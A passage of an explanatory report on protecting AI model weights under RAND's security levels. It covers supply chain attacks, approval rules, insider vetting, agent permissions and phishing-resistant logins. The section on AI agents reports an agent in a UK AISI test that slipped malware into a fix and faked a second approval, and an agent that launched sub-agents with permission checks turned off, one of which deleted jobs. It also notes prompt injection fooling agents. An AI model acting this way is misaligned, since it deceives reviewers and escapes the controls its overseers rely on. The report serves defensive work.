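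OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware also infected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories they could access. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace the certificates. It found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems, or had altered its software. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun setting devices to reject very new packages, but these two did not have the setting yet.

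Neither OpenAI nor SLSA names the attacker. The malware targeted credentials rather than weights, but it ran with the employees' access. The same malware would have been much more dangerous on the device of someone who could export weights.

### An inventory, then an allowlist

At levels 1 and 2, RAND asks developers to check the reputation of important software and the security of their suppliers. Level 3 adds an inventory of all software on the organisation's devices. The inventory should include the components inside each program, so that a security team that learns of an infected library can tell at once which machines have it. RAND notes that 11 percent of Java codebases still had the Log4Shell flaw long after a fix came out.

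At level 3, the developer blocks software it knows to be a problem. At level 4, only approved applications may run on devices with access. Reviewers check each application for significant vulnerabilities before approving it, and remove it if they later suspect it. RAND allows exceptions for an "important business need", which could undermine the rule if managers use them freely. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, counts Anthropic's allowlist as a level 4 measure.

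A list of approved applications would not have stopped the Axios or TanStack malware, because an approved package manager installed it and an approved interpreter ran it. The developer has to approve packages as well. It can keep reviewed packages in an internal store, identify each one by its hash, and block downloads from anywhere else.

A minimum age for new packages helps against attacks that are discovered quickly. It is little use against a patient state, since the XZ backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks and the SolarWinds one for almost nine months. Waiting also delays security fixes. RAND's level 3 rules require critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from finding a flaw to confirming a working attack has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A developer that sets a waiting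 period therefore needs a faster route for urgent fixes, in which someone reads each change before it is installed.

### What SLSA Level 3 proves

RAND requires all software at level 4 to meet Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The levels concern provenance, a record of which source code and build platform produced a file:

- **Level 1:** the record exists.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build platform creates and signs it.
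- **Level 3:** the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach.

A Level 3 record is strong evidence that a particular platform built a file from particular source code, without interference from another build, but not that the source code is safe. It protects only customers who check that the platform and source are the ones they expect.

| Attack | Would SLSA Level 3 have stopped it? | What else could have helped |
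|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Probably, unless the intruders also controlled the build platform | Building the program again on separate machines and comparing the results |
| XZ Utils | No, but it would have removed one hiding place | Building from the public repository and examining the test files |
| TanStack | Yes | An alert when a failed release job publishes a package |

A Level 3 platform starts each build in a clean environment, so the SolarWinds intruders could not have left a program waiting for the next build. But an intruder with full control of the platform could alter each new environment, and the signed record would still list the correct source. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, proposes running builds inside trusted execution environments to guard against this.

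Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer. The SLSA draft acknowledges that its controls cannot directly stop a producer who decides to publish malicious code, or someone who tricks a reviewer into approving it. A Level 3 record for the release archive would have forced Jia Tan to put the activating script in the public repository, where someone might have noticed it. SLSA 1.2 adds separate levels for source code, which record whether a change was reviewed. These levels would have offered little protection in a project with two maintainers, one of them malicious.

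According to SLSA, the platform that built the infected TanStack packages met only Level 2, because builds shared a cache and could reach the signing identity. Some reports had described the packages as having valid Level 3 records. The signatures were genuine and the records named the correct repository and release job, but a valid signature does not prove that builds were isolated. A developer should therefore ask for evidence of the isolation itself.

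### Checking the whole dependency tree

A program can meet SLSA Level 3 even if the libraries it uses do not, so RAND wants developers to verify the full dependency tree separately, including every library the program uses, every library those use, and so on. In the Axios attack, the malware was in an extra package that the infected versions installed, so someone who read only Axios's own code could have missed it.

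Most open-source projects do not yet publish SLSA records for their code and builds. A developer can instead rebuild each library from source on its own SLSA Level 3 build platform. This guards against an attack on the supplier's build system, but a rebuilt copy of XZ could still contain the backdoor, so someone also has to review the source.

Machine-learning software is especially difficult to secure because frameworks such as CUDA, TensorFlow and PyTorch have many dependencies, and RAND warns that such software can also be too flexible to secure reliably. In December 2022, an attacker exploited one of PyTorch's dependencies by uploading a malicious package to a public index under the same name as a component on PyTorch's own index. People who installed PyTorch's daily test version got the malicious package instead, and it stole data from their machines.

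By 2026 developers had better tools for tracing such components. The SLSA draft sets out three levels for handling dependencies, starting with recording them and going on to controlling how they enter and screening them for malware. It also proposes a Level 4 for builds, which requires the build record to list every component used. Both would have made the PyTorch substitution easier to catch. But developers can trace thousands of components without reviewing their code, and machine learning frameworks still depend on far more code than a security team can read closely.

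### Firmware in AI chips and network cards

Firmware is the software built into hardware. At level 4, RAND requires an audit of the firmware source code for all hardware used in devices. In 2024, RAND identified network cards and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, as a particularly large gap.

GPUs and network cards have their own processors and firmware, and can read parts of the server's memory without going through the main processor. A malicious network card could send what it reads directly over the network. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. It affected chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, but not NVIDIA's.

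There has been some progress since then. Independent laboratories review hardware makers' firmware through a programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group. They publish short reports that identify the exact version by its hash. Newer AI chips can also attest which firmware they are running, so a developer can check that a chip runs the version the laboratory reviewed. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux driver modules, but not of the firmware on the chip itself. Reviews remain voluntary, and a short public report gives a developer much less assurance than reading the code would.

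### Holding suppliers to the same standard

Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security equal to the developer's own. RAND introduces this rule at level 3, so a developer at level 4 should require level 4 security from these suppliers. The rule covers mundane services, which can also give intruders a way in, as when the US retailer Target's customer data was breached through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

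Such a rule has to cover suppliers' own suppliers, as the breach at Mercor shows. Mercor supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It was one of thousands of organisations affected by malicious code in LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services, according to teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The breach exposed customer data and information about AI training, and Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). An AI developer could have reviewed Mercor's own security carefully and still missed the weak point, because it was at Mercor's supplier.

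Contractors can also weaken access controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The group could use the model, which is much less serious than obtaining its weights.

A large vendor can accept security requirements in a contract, but a volunteer like Collin cannot provide the roughly 100-person security team that RAND expects at level 4. The AI developer therefore has to review volunteer-maintained software itself or stop using it.

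### Rebuild or isolate

RAND expects that either securing the popular frameworks or building an in-house replacement would take a very large effort. At level 4, it allows a developer to use some software it has not fully reviewed if the developer limits what that software can do. It requires most software to come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier only at level 5.

Isolation is more practical for training and research, because researchers need the frameworks' flexibility and an enclosure makes a hidden backdoor much less useful. The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact its operators, and the XZ backdoor needed an incoming connection. A malicious component inside the enclosure could still read the weights, but would have to send them out within the output cap. Isolation does not prevent sabotage or the theft of something as small as an encryption key.

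Rebuilding is more realistic for the program that serves models to the public, because it needs only a small part of a framework. A developer can write a smaller program for its own models, with few outside libraries, and review it thoroughly. The developer then has to update that program for each new chip and model design, and find bugs that users of a popular framework might have found first.

Few AI developers can design their own chips, as Google does, so most have to rely mainly on isolating the hardware they buy. A server can encrypt data before it reaches the network card, so the card never handles readable weights. A GPU has to read the weights to run the model, so a developer should audit the GPU's firmware first and enforce the output cap on separate, simpler hardware from another supplier.

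## Limiting who can act, and requiring several people to approve

However carefully a developer has checked its software and hardware, engineers still have to restart servers, change settings and update the code that reads the weights. A state that bribes one of these engineers, or takes over their account, can do whatever that engineer can do. A developer can give fewer people this access and require more than one person to approve the most dangerous actions. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders.

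### How many people should have access

Level 4 keeps three caps from level 3. At most 100 people may run their own code next to the weights, with limited output, 50 may work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and 20 may make copies. If nobody is on more than one list, up to 170 people can have one of these kinds of access. The caps don't apply to customers, who only receive the model's answers.

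RAND's experts disagreed about whether this is strict enough. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance per year of coming under an intruder's control, whether through a bribe or a hacked account, and that these chances are independent. For a group of n people:

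chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99^n

chance of at least two = 1 − 0.99^n − n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

| People with access | Intruder controls at least one | Intruder controls at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the last column somewhat overstates the danger, because an intruder would usually need to control both people at the same time. A small group is especially valuable when an action needs two people. Going from 100 people to 20 makes an intruder about 3.5 times less likely to control anyone, but about 16 times less likely to control two.

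The type of access also matters, because a hacked researcher who can take out only a little data each month is a much smaller problem than one who can copy the weights. RAND thinks narrower interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, and its cap on the number of people who can copy the weights is already in the low tens. The experts' dispute matters most for the 50 people with direct access, since a strict output limit probably does more to contain the other 100 than removing some of them from the access list.

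The calculation assumes that each person's risk is independent, which is wrong if everyone has the same laptop with the same management software. Suppose there is a further 5 percent chance per year that a state finds a fault that lets it into all the laptops at once. The chance that it controls the laptops of at least two of 20 people then rises from 1.7 to 6.6 percent. Requiring a third approver would cut that only to 5.1 percent, whereas with independent risks it would cut the chance from 1.7 to 0.1 percent. The developer would gain more by giving approvers different kinds of device, managed by separate systems.

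RAND's caps also leave out people who could give themselves access. The three lists may omit engineers who edit the code that reads the weights and administrators who control the lists. A developer should count these people too, along with any cloud provider staff who have similar powers.

### Making two people agree

RAND's definition of a sensitive action covers direct access to the weights, changes to any code that can read them, and changes to other code or settings that affect the system's security. From level 3, at least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, and security staff must review any sensitive action before it takes effect. The developer should apply the same rule to the access lists and the approval system, because anyone who could change them on their own could bypass all the other controls.

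RAND doesn't specify whether the person who wrote a change counts as one of its two approvers. An intruder needs to control two people if the writer counts, and three if the developer requires two other approvers.

A machine has to enforce the approval rule, which it can do by tying each approval to the exact change. Each approver reads the change on their own device and signs a hash of it with their own security key. The system checks the signatures before making the change. If anyone edits the change after approval, the hash no longer matches and the approvers have to review it again. Some code review tools keep an old approval valid after later edits unless the developer changes a setting, so an author could get a harmless change approved and then add harmful code.

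RAND warns about flaws in the approval software, forced changes, and direct edits to the files. One person may also control two accounts, and so can an AI agent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent offered a real open-source project a bug fix with hidden malware, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved it. To prevent this, a developer has to tie every approving account to a different, verified employee.

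Approvers also stop paying attention if they see too many harmless requests. Anthropic's staff often have to approve the coding agent's commands before they run. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost nothing the staff review is malicious. These employees were checking their own assistant's work, but a second approver could easily become inattentive for the same reason. The developer should therefore require approval for few enough actions that people can read each request properly.

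### Why level 4 adds a 24-hour wait

An intruder who controls two employees' laptops can propose a change on one and approve it on the other within a minute. To stop an attacker from pushing a malicious change through overnight this way, RAND's level 4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface code and releasing it. The wait gives other people time to see the change and block it.

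A waiting period works only if someone looks at the proposed change before it takes effect. The system should notify people besides the approvers through a channel that an intruder on their laptops cannot block, such as a screen in the security team's office. A developer may also want to count only working days, since a change proposed on a Saturday could go unread until Monday. A one-day wait is unlikely to be long enough to find code as well hidden as the XZ backdoor.

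The one-day wait should rarely delay urgent repairs. Engineers can return to the last approved version immediately, because it contains no new code. The wait also fits within RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates to production systems. If intruders are exploiting a flaw in the interface, the developer can shut the interface down until the fix is ready.

### Administrator tiers and the machines they use

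Administrators can install software, create accounts and change how a system works. A developer can limit the damage from a hacked administrator by dividing systems into tiers:

- **Top tier:** the weight enclosures and everything that decides who may do what, including the identity provider, the key service, the build service and the approval system
- **Middle tier:** ordinary servers and business applications
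- **Bottom tier:** employees' laptops and phones

Administrators have a separate account for each tier they work in, and an account from one tier cannot log in to another. An intruder who tricks a helpdesk worker into giving up a login may get control of some laptops but cannot use that login on the key service.

The tiers only work if staff control each system from a machine that is at least as trusted as that system. An attacker who controls an administrator's laptop can wait for the administrator to log in and then send commands as the administrator. A security key does not prevent this, because the login is genuine.

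The rule also applies to indirect control. If a management service can install software on an administrator's laptop, and that laptop can control a weight server, then anyone who runs the management service can also control the weight server. The security team should trace every such chain back from the weights and treat each system in it as top tier. Backup software and monitoring tools are often part of these chains because they have broad rights on many machines. Midnight Blizzard used such a chain to get from a neglected test application to executives' email.

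Top-tier administrators therefore need dedicated workstations that have no email or general web browsing, run only approved programs, and connect only to the systems they manage. They use a second computer for everything else. Doing the sensitive work in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on an ordinary laptop breaks the rule, because an intruder who controls the laptop also controls the virtual machine. At level 4, RAND calls for every device with sensitive access to give attackers far fewer openings than a standard operating system does, and suggests systems such as Chromebooks or Qubes OS.

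### Rights that expire, and accounts for emergencies

RAND says that from level 3 up, nobody should have persistent access. Engineers instead request special rights for one task at a time, and the rights expire afterward. An intruder who takes over an administrator's workstation therefore has to wait for a suitable task or make a request that other people will see.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. It does not give the numbers, so outsiders cannot compare them with RAND's caps.

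Short sessions make a stolen login less useful, but an hour is enough time to copy the weights over a fast data centre link. Time limits on access therefore need to be combined with a limit on how much data can leave.

The login or approval system may fail, so developers usually keep a few emergency accounts that work without it. An attacker could use these accounts to get around all the other controls. Common precautions are to keep the passwords offline in separate safes, split each password so that two people have to combine their halves, and alert the whole security team whenever anyone uses one of the accounts. The team replaces the password after each use and tests the accounts regularly.

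An emergency account should be able to repair the login system but not read the weights or release their key. Someone repairing the login system could still give themselves access for later. The key service should therefore reject any access rights granted during the emergency until other staff have reviewed them.

### One maintenance request from start to finish

Suppose a server that runs the model keeps crashing, and an engineer suspects a network setting. At a level 4 developer, the repair could go like this:

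1. The engineer files a request that names the server, the commands to run and the time needed. The system confirms that the engineer is on the list of administrators for that tier and has passed the latest screening.
2. A colleague and a member of the security team read the request on their own workstations. Both sign it.
3. The system takes the server out of service and clears the weights and their key from its memory. The engineer can now work on a machine that contains nothing worth stealing.
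4. The engineer receives rights to this one server for one hour, usable only from one dedicated workstation. A gateway between the two records every command and blocks any that the request does not list.
5. The engineer finds the faulty setting but has no right to change it on the server. They propose the change in the code repository instead, and the rights expire.
6. Two other people approve the change. Because the setting affects the interface to the weights, it waits 24 hours, while other servers handle the traffic.
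7. The build service produces a new version. The server starts it, proves through attestation that it is running approved code, and receives the key again.
8. A reviewer compares the gateway's record with the original request and closes it.

An intruder who controlled only the engineer's workstation could see an empty server and propose a bad change, but could not approve the change. These safeguards take several people's time and add about a day's delay, so the developer needs spare servers.

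### Vetting employees

Approval rules cannot help if the approvers are working for the same state. RAND describes several ways states recruit insiders. They may offer money, threaten an employee's relatives, or appeal to someone's beliefs, as Cuba did with Ana Montes, who spied from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. A recruiter may also persuade an employee to copy one apparently unimportant file, then threaten to report the copying unless the employee does more.

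A state can also train agents and have them apply for jobs. Many organisations look for similar candidates, so the state may have suitable people ready before it chooses a target.

At level 3, the developer does background checks on all employees and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or sensitive systems. Level 4 adds an insider programme with two tiers. The first covers everyone who can use the internal network or code, and should match the US government's National Insider Threat Policy for organisations that handle classified information. The second covers people with direct access to the weights, and RAND models it on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This tier involves some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. It should also include the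 administrators with the highest privileges, who may be able to give themselves access to the weights.

People still need vetting even if they are granted access only when they need it. Anthropic says its current protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines to include people who can request temporary access to systems that process weights.

Screening is better at finding new problems, such as sudden debts, than at exposing a well-prepared agent with real qualifications and a clean record. Montes went undetected for years in organisations that could investigate their staff more thoroughly than a company can. Colleagues may notice things that screening misses. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes before the arrest. The figure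 covers only insiders who were caught, and after an arrest people may reinterpret what they saw, but it is a good reason to make reporting easy.

RAND also recommends giving employees clear instructions for reporting suspicions about colleagues, including contacts outside the company, such as the FBI, in case a senior official is involved. An employee who is being blackmailed is more likely to come forward if the company has promised to help. RAND recommends occasional integrity tests as well. It says nobody is sure how well these tests predict misconduct, but that at least some kinds deter it.

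### Vetting investors

A state may find it easier to put pressure on the developer than on an employee. For example, an investor could promote a partnership with another institution whose software then gets legitimate access to the developer's systems. The developer might never realise that a state was behind the partnership.

Level 4 therefore requires thorough vetting of investors and others with influence. RAND suggests using the US Defense Department's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence to decide which roles and relationships to check. A publicly traded company cannot investigate every buyer, so it should focus on large shareholders, board members, major lenders and anyone whose contract gives them access to technical information. It should also apply its security rules, including the level 4 ban on outsiders' access to the weights, to partnerships that investors propose.

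### Service accounts and AI agents

RAND wrote its caps for people, but programs also have accounts, called service accounts. For example, the program that answers customers' questions needs one to obtain the key to the weights. RAND tells developers to track which services and processes have access and to remove rights they don't need, but it doesn't cap how many can have access. An ordinary service account is fairly easy to restrict, because the developer can tie it to one approved program that does one job.

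AI agents are harder to restrict because what they do depends on what they read. They also do much of the work at leading developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase. At Google, AI generates 75 percent of new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

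The simplest arrangement is to give an agent its operator's permissions, but this can give it far more access than it needs. Amazon had a brief outage in December 2025 while an engineer was using its coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. On either account, the permissions were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but The Stack noted that it did not say who counts as a peer.

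An agent can also start other agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started several sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, so the company found out only because of the deletion. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. A cap on the number of people would have counted the employee and all of these agents as one person.

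A developer could adapt the rules for people as follows:

- Every agent has its own account, a named human owner, and rights that cover one task and then expire. A sub-agent never gets more rights than the agent that started it.
- An agent and its operator count as one party, so neither can approve the other's changes.
- Agents may review changes, but they never replace a required human approver.
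- No agent can copy the weights or change the access lists.

Limiting the number of agents is less useful than limiting the number of people, because copies of the same model have the same weaknesses. A web page or file may contain hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for its owner's, and as with the shared laptop, if they fool one copy they will probably fool the others. Shared weaknesses also affect review. In addition to human review, Anthropic has a Claude model check whether each proposed code change does what its description says. This check is useful, but when Claude also wrote the code, the author and the reviewer may miss the same things.

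Human reviewers have a different problem, which is the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2024, according to The Next Web. No developer can expect two people to study that much code closely, but two people can closely study the code that reads the weights if the developer keeps it short and seldom changes it.

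## Logins that cannot be phished or copied

A system that requires two people to approve a change can only check that two accounts approved it. An intruder who can log in as both people can approve any change. Passwords are easy to steal, so most companies also ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a tap on a phone, but both ordinary criminals and states can get past these checks too.

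### How a relay defeats codes and prompts

In July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages within a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare (2022) worked out how the attack was meant to go:

1. The employee types a username and password into the fake page, which forwards them to the attacker at once.
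2. The attacker enters them on the real page, which asks for a one-time code.
3. The fake page asks the employee for the code and forwards that too.
4. The attacker uses the code before it expires.

Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a phishing page. The attacker tried to log in with them but failed, because Cloudflare requires a hardware security key instead of a code. A similar attack on the communications company Twilio at around the same time succeeded.

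Typed codes can be phished because they work for whoever enters them first. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the agency's login guidelines, explains that typing a code does not tie it to a particular login session. Phone prompts can fail in the same way, because the attacker's login attempt triggers a genuine prompt just when the employee expects one. An attacker with the password can also send prompts repeatedly until the employee approves one to make them stop.

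Some apps make the employee copy a number from the login page to the phone. This prevents careless approvals, but a fake page can display the number from the real one. NIST does not count any of these methods as phishing-resistant.

### A FIDO2 login, step by step

FIDO2 is a set of open standards for logging in with a cryptographic key. The employee first registers an authenticator, which may be a small USB security key, a phone or a chip in a laptop. The authenticator creates a new pair of keys for that one site. The site stores the public key, and the authenticator keeps the private key. A login then works as follows:

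1. The site sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser notes the address of the page the employee is on and asks the authenticator for a key that belongs to that site.
3. The employee touches the authenticator and may also enter a PIN or scan a fingerprint, which unlocks the private key.
4. The authenticator signs the login: *signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ hash(client data))*. The authenticator data identifies the site and records the touch. The client data contains the challenge and the page's address, and ‖ means that the two parts are joined together.
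5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

The relay fails at step 2, even if the employee does not notice anything wrong. The attacker can forward the real site's challenge, but the employee's browser is on the fake address, so it will not ask for the real site's key, and no key exists for the fake address. Even if the attacker obtained a signature, it would contain the wrong address and fail at step 5.

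A passkey (a FIDO2 login key) gives weaker protection when a site accepts it from more web addresses. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports that the latest version of the browser standard, published in August 2026, lets one passkey cover at least five related domains. This is convenient for a shop with several national websites, but for access to weights a developer should accept only one exact address, because an intruder might take over a neglected address on a longer list.

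A state could also obtain a false certificate for the real site and redirect the employee's traffic to its own server, which the browser would then treat as the real site. NIST therefore considers channel binding more secure than tying the login to the site's address. In channel binding, the user's device signs a value unique to the encrypted connection, so an attacker cannot use the signature on another connection. Client certificates work this way, and US government identity cards use them.

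### Which kind of key suits the weights

All three common ways of storing the private key stop an ordinary relay attack, but they differ in how an attacker could get or misuse the key.

| | Where the private key is | Main remaining danger | Suitable for access to weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synced passkey | On several devices, copied through a cloud account | An intruder takes over the cloud account or adds a device to it | No |
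| Device-bound passkey | In a chip inside one laptop or phone | Malware on the device misuses the key without copying it | As a second check on the device |
| Separate security key | In a small device that does nothing else | Theft of the key, or malware that misuses a touch | Yes, with a PIN |

NIST bars synced passkeys from its highest assurance level because software can copy their private keys. At that level, the private key must stay in protected hardware, and the user must do something at each login, such as press a button, which makes it harder for malware to use the key unnoticed.

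Phone logins are also vulnerable to an attacker nearby. An employee can log in on a computer by scanning a QR code with a phone, and a short-range wireless signal confirms that the two devices are close together. This prevents an attacker in another country from getting in by sending the employee a QR code for the attacker's own login. But NIST allows a range of up to 240 metres, the longest it expects from Bluetooth. A standard state operation could put someone in a parked car within that range, or use an infected laptop in the room.

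The best login for access to the weights is a separate security key combined with a certificate held in the security chip of an approved workstation. A thief would then need the key, its PIN and the workstation. The developer can also require each security key to prove its make and model when an employee registers it, which keeps out software that imitates a key.

RAND treats hardware security keys as basic equipment. Its level 1 accepts text messages and authentication apps, but level 2 requires a hardware key for any sensitive action. The user must touch the key either for every such action or whenever about 60 seconds have passed since the last touch. Level 4 adds automatic checks on the device but no new way for a person to log in. Like any time limit on access, the 60-second rule also needs an output cap.

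### How well security keys have worked

Google began requiring security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. Cloudflare (2022) reported that it had accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021 and had seen no successful phishing since introducing security keys. Microsoft's phishing-resistant logins now cover almost all its users and devices.

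Both phishing records are self-reported and cover only the attacks the companies knew about. Still, Google is an obvious target for states, and the 2022 attack was close to a controlled test because the attacker had three correct passwords but could not log in.

Cloudflare's next serious intruder got in with stolen credentials, without phishing anyone. In October 2023 hackers broke into Okta, the company that runs Cloudflare's login service, and took credentials belonging to Okta's customers. Cloudflare failed to replace one access token and three service account credentials because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, it wrongly believed they were unused. In November an intruder used them to reach internal documentation and a limited amount of source code, as Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* describes. The Record reported that Cloudflare believed a state was behind the attack.

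Programs can't touch a security key, so their credentials need other protection, such as expiring quickly and working on only one machine. After a supplier is breached, the safe course is to replace every credential the supplier could have exposed, including those that seem unused.

### Real logins that let an attacker in

Some devices, such as televisions and meeting-room screens, have no convenient keyboard. To log in on one, the user reads a short code from its screen and types it into the service's website on another device. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts such a login and sends the code to an employee, perhaps as part of a meeting invitation. When the employee enters the code on Microsoft's real page and logs in normally, the attacker's machine receives the tokens.

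A security key does not help here, because the address is correct and the signature is valid. Taiwo and Dubree (2026), in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, point out that even the prompts the victim approves are genuine.

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) traced one campaign against governments, charities and companies to August 2024. By 2026 criminals could rent the whole attack from a service called EvilTokens. Device codes normally expire after 15 minutes, so the service generates them on demand. According to Coralogix's *Evil Token*, Microsoft saw 10 to 15 new campaigns a day from mid-March, with hundreds of organisations compromised daily.

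Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in September, according to Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026), but attackers kept using the technique. In November one operation registered 468 fake devices to 326 accounts at 305 organisations, according to the security company Huntress's figures in ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). Each fake device gave the attackers a long-lasting token that still worked after the victim changed their password, so administrators had to delete the device to end the access.

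A developer can block device-code logins. Microsoft released a ready-made policy for this in 2025, although Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* warns that it can interfere with registering legitimate devices. Huntress also found that about a quarter of customers who had paid for the feature that enforces such policies had not set it up.

Consent phishing is a similar attack in which the attacker creates an application with a harmless name and the employee agrees, on a genuine page, to let it read files or mail. The application then has its own access, as did the one Midnight Blizzard took over. Only administrators should be able to approve new applications, and no outside application should have access to systems that hold weights.

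### Fallback and recovery

Many sites that accept security keys also offer "another way to log in". An attacker running a relay can choose that option, or make the relay look like an old browser that doesn't support keys, and then ask the employee for a code. An account is only as safe as the weakest login method it allows, so a developer that registers keys also has to remove the other methods.

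Attackers can also add their own login method to an account. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign in which attackers used messages about passkeys to take over accounts, then changed the accounts' login methods to keep their access. Employees had reason to expect such messages because many companies were introducing passkeys. Registering a new key should require touching an existing one and getting approval from a second person.

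The help desk is often the easiest way around a security key. An attacker calls, pretends to be an employee who has lost their key, and persuades staff to reset the account. Knowing the employee's manager, birthday and staff number is poor proof of identity, because an attacker may know them too. A familiar voice is also poor proof, and NIST already bans voice matching as a way to log in. Printed recovery codes avoid the phone call, but an attacker can steal them through a fake login page like any other code.

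A developer can use a slower account recovery process for the few people with access to weights. Each person registers two keys at the start and keeps the spare in a company safe, so losing one does not require a reset. If both are lost, two members of the security team check the employee's identity in person. The help desk cannot reset these accounts. The new key could give access to email immediately but to the weights only a day later, after the system has notified the employee's colleagues.

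### Stolen sessions and infected machines

Touching a security key for every page would be tedious, so after a login the site gives the browser a session token, usually a small file called a cookie. Anyone who copies the token is logged in too. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's network in 2021 by replaying a token captured from an engineer. Malware can take cookies from a laptop, and a relay can collect them if the employee logs in with a code.

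A device-bound session makes a stolen login cookie much less useful. At login, the browser has the computer's security chip create a key pair and sends the site the public key. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the browser has to sign a new challenge with the private key, which cannot leave the chip. A thief using the cookie on another machine loses access when it expires.

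Browsers have been slow to support tying login tokens to a user's device. An earlier standard for this, Token Binding, lost the support of most major browser makers, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. In 2025 Google began testing a newer design, Device Bound Session Credentials, with business customers who used Chrome on Windows. It works only if both the browser and the website support it, so a developer that relies on outside services has to check whether each one does.

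A developer can already protect tokens this way on its own internal systems, because browsers and server software have supported client certificates for many years. The workstation's chip holds the certificate's private key, and the server can reject any token that arrives over a connection without the matching certificate. Staff have to issue and replace the certificates, and equipment that decrypts traffic for inspection can break this check. These problems are manageable for a few internal services.

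Binding a session to a device does not help if the attacker can register the device. In the November campaign, the attackers registered fake computers and got long-lasting tokens for them. The developer should issue certificates only to machines it has bought and checked.

Malware on the employee's own machine is the hardest case because it doesn't need to copy anything. It can misuse an open session, or wait for the employee to touch the security key and use that touch for a different login. The fake page used against Cloudflare was also built to download software that would have let the attacker control the victim's computer. Requiring frequent touches limits how much malware can do, but an ordinary security key has no screen to show what the employee is approving, so staff still need dedicated workstations.

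### Checking for weaker paths

The developer can check which login methods employees' accounts accept by using test accounts that have the same rules as real ones but no access to real weights. A list of employees who have registered security keys is not enough, because it doesn't show whether their accounts also accept other methods.

| Test | Result if the path is closed |
|---|---|
| List every login method on each account that can reach the weights | Only approved hardware keys appear |
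| Log in through a relay page, then choose "another way" | The site offers no other method |
| Start a device-code login and enter the code with a valid key | The service refuses to issue tokens |
| Ask an ordinary user to approve an unknown application | The request goes to an administrator |
| Copy a session cookie to another computer | The server rejects it immediately, or within minutes |
| Register a new key or computer from a session that is already open | The system demands an existing key and a second person's approval |
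| Call the help desk and claim to have lost both keys | Staff cannot reset the account and report the call |
| Disable an account while it has open sessions and a registered device | All of its access ends within a set time |
| Search for service credentials that a supplier's breach could have exposed | Every one is newer than the breach |

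## The identity provider as a single point of failure

Employees use a security key to prove their identity to the identity provider. The code repository, the mail server and most other systems don't check the key themselves. They rely on a token from the provider that confirms who the employee is, so an intruder who can produce tokens doesn't need anyone's security key.

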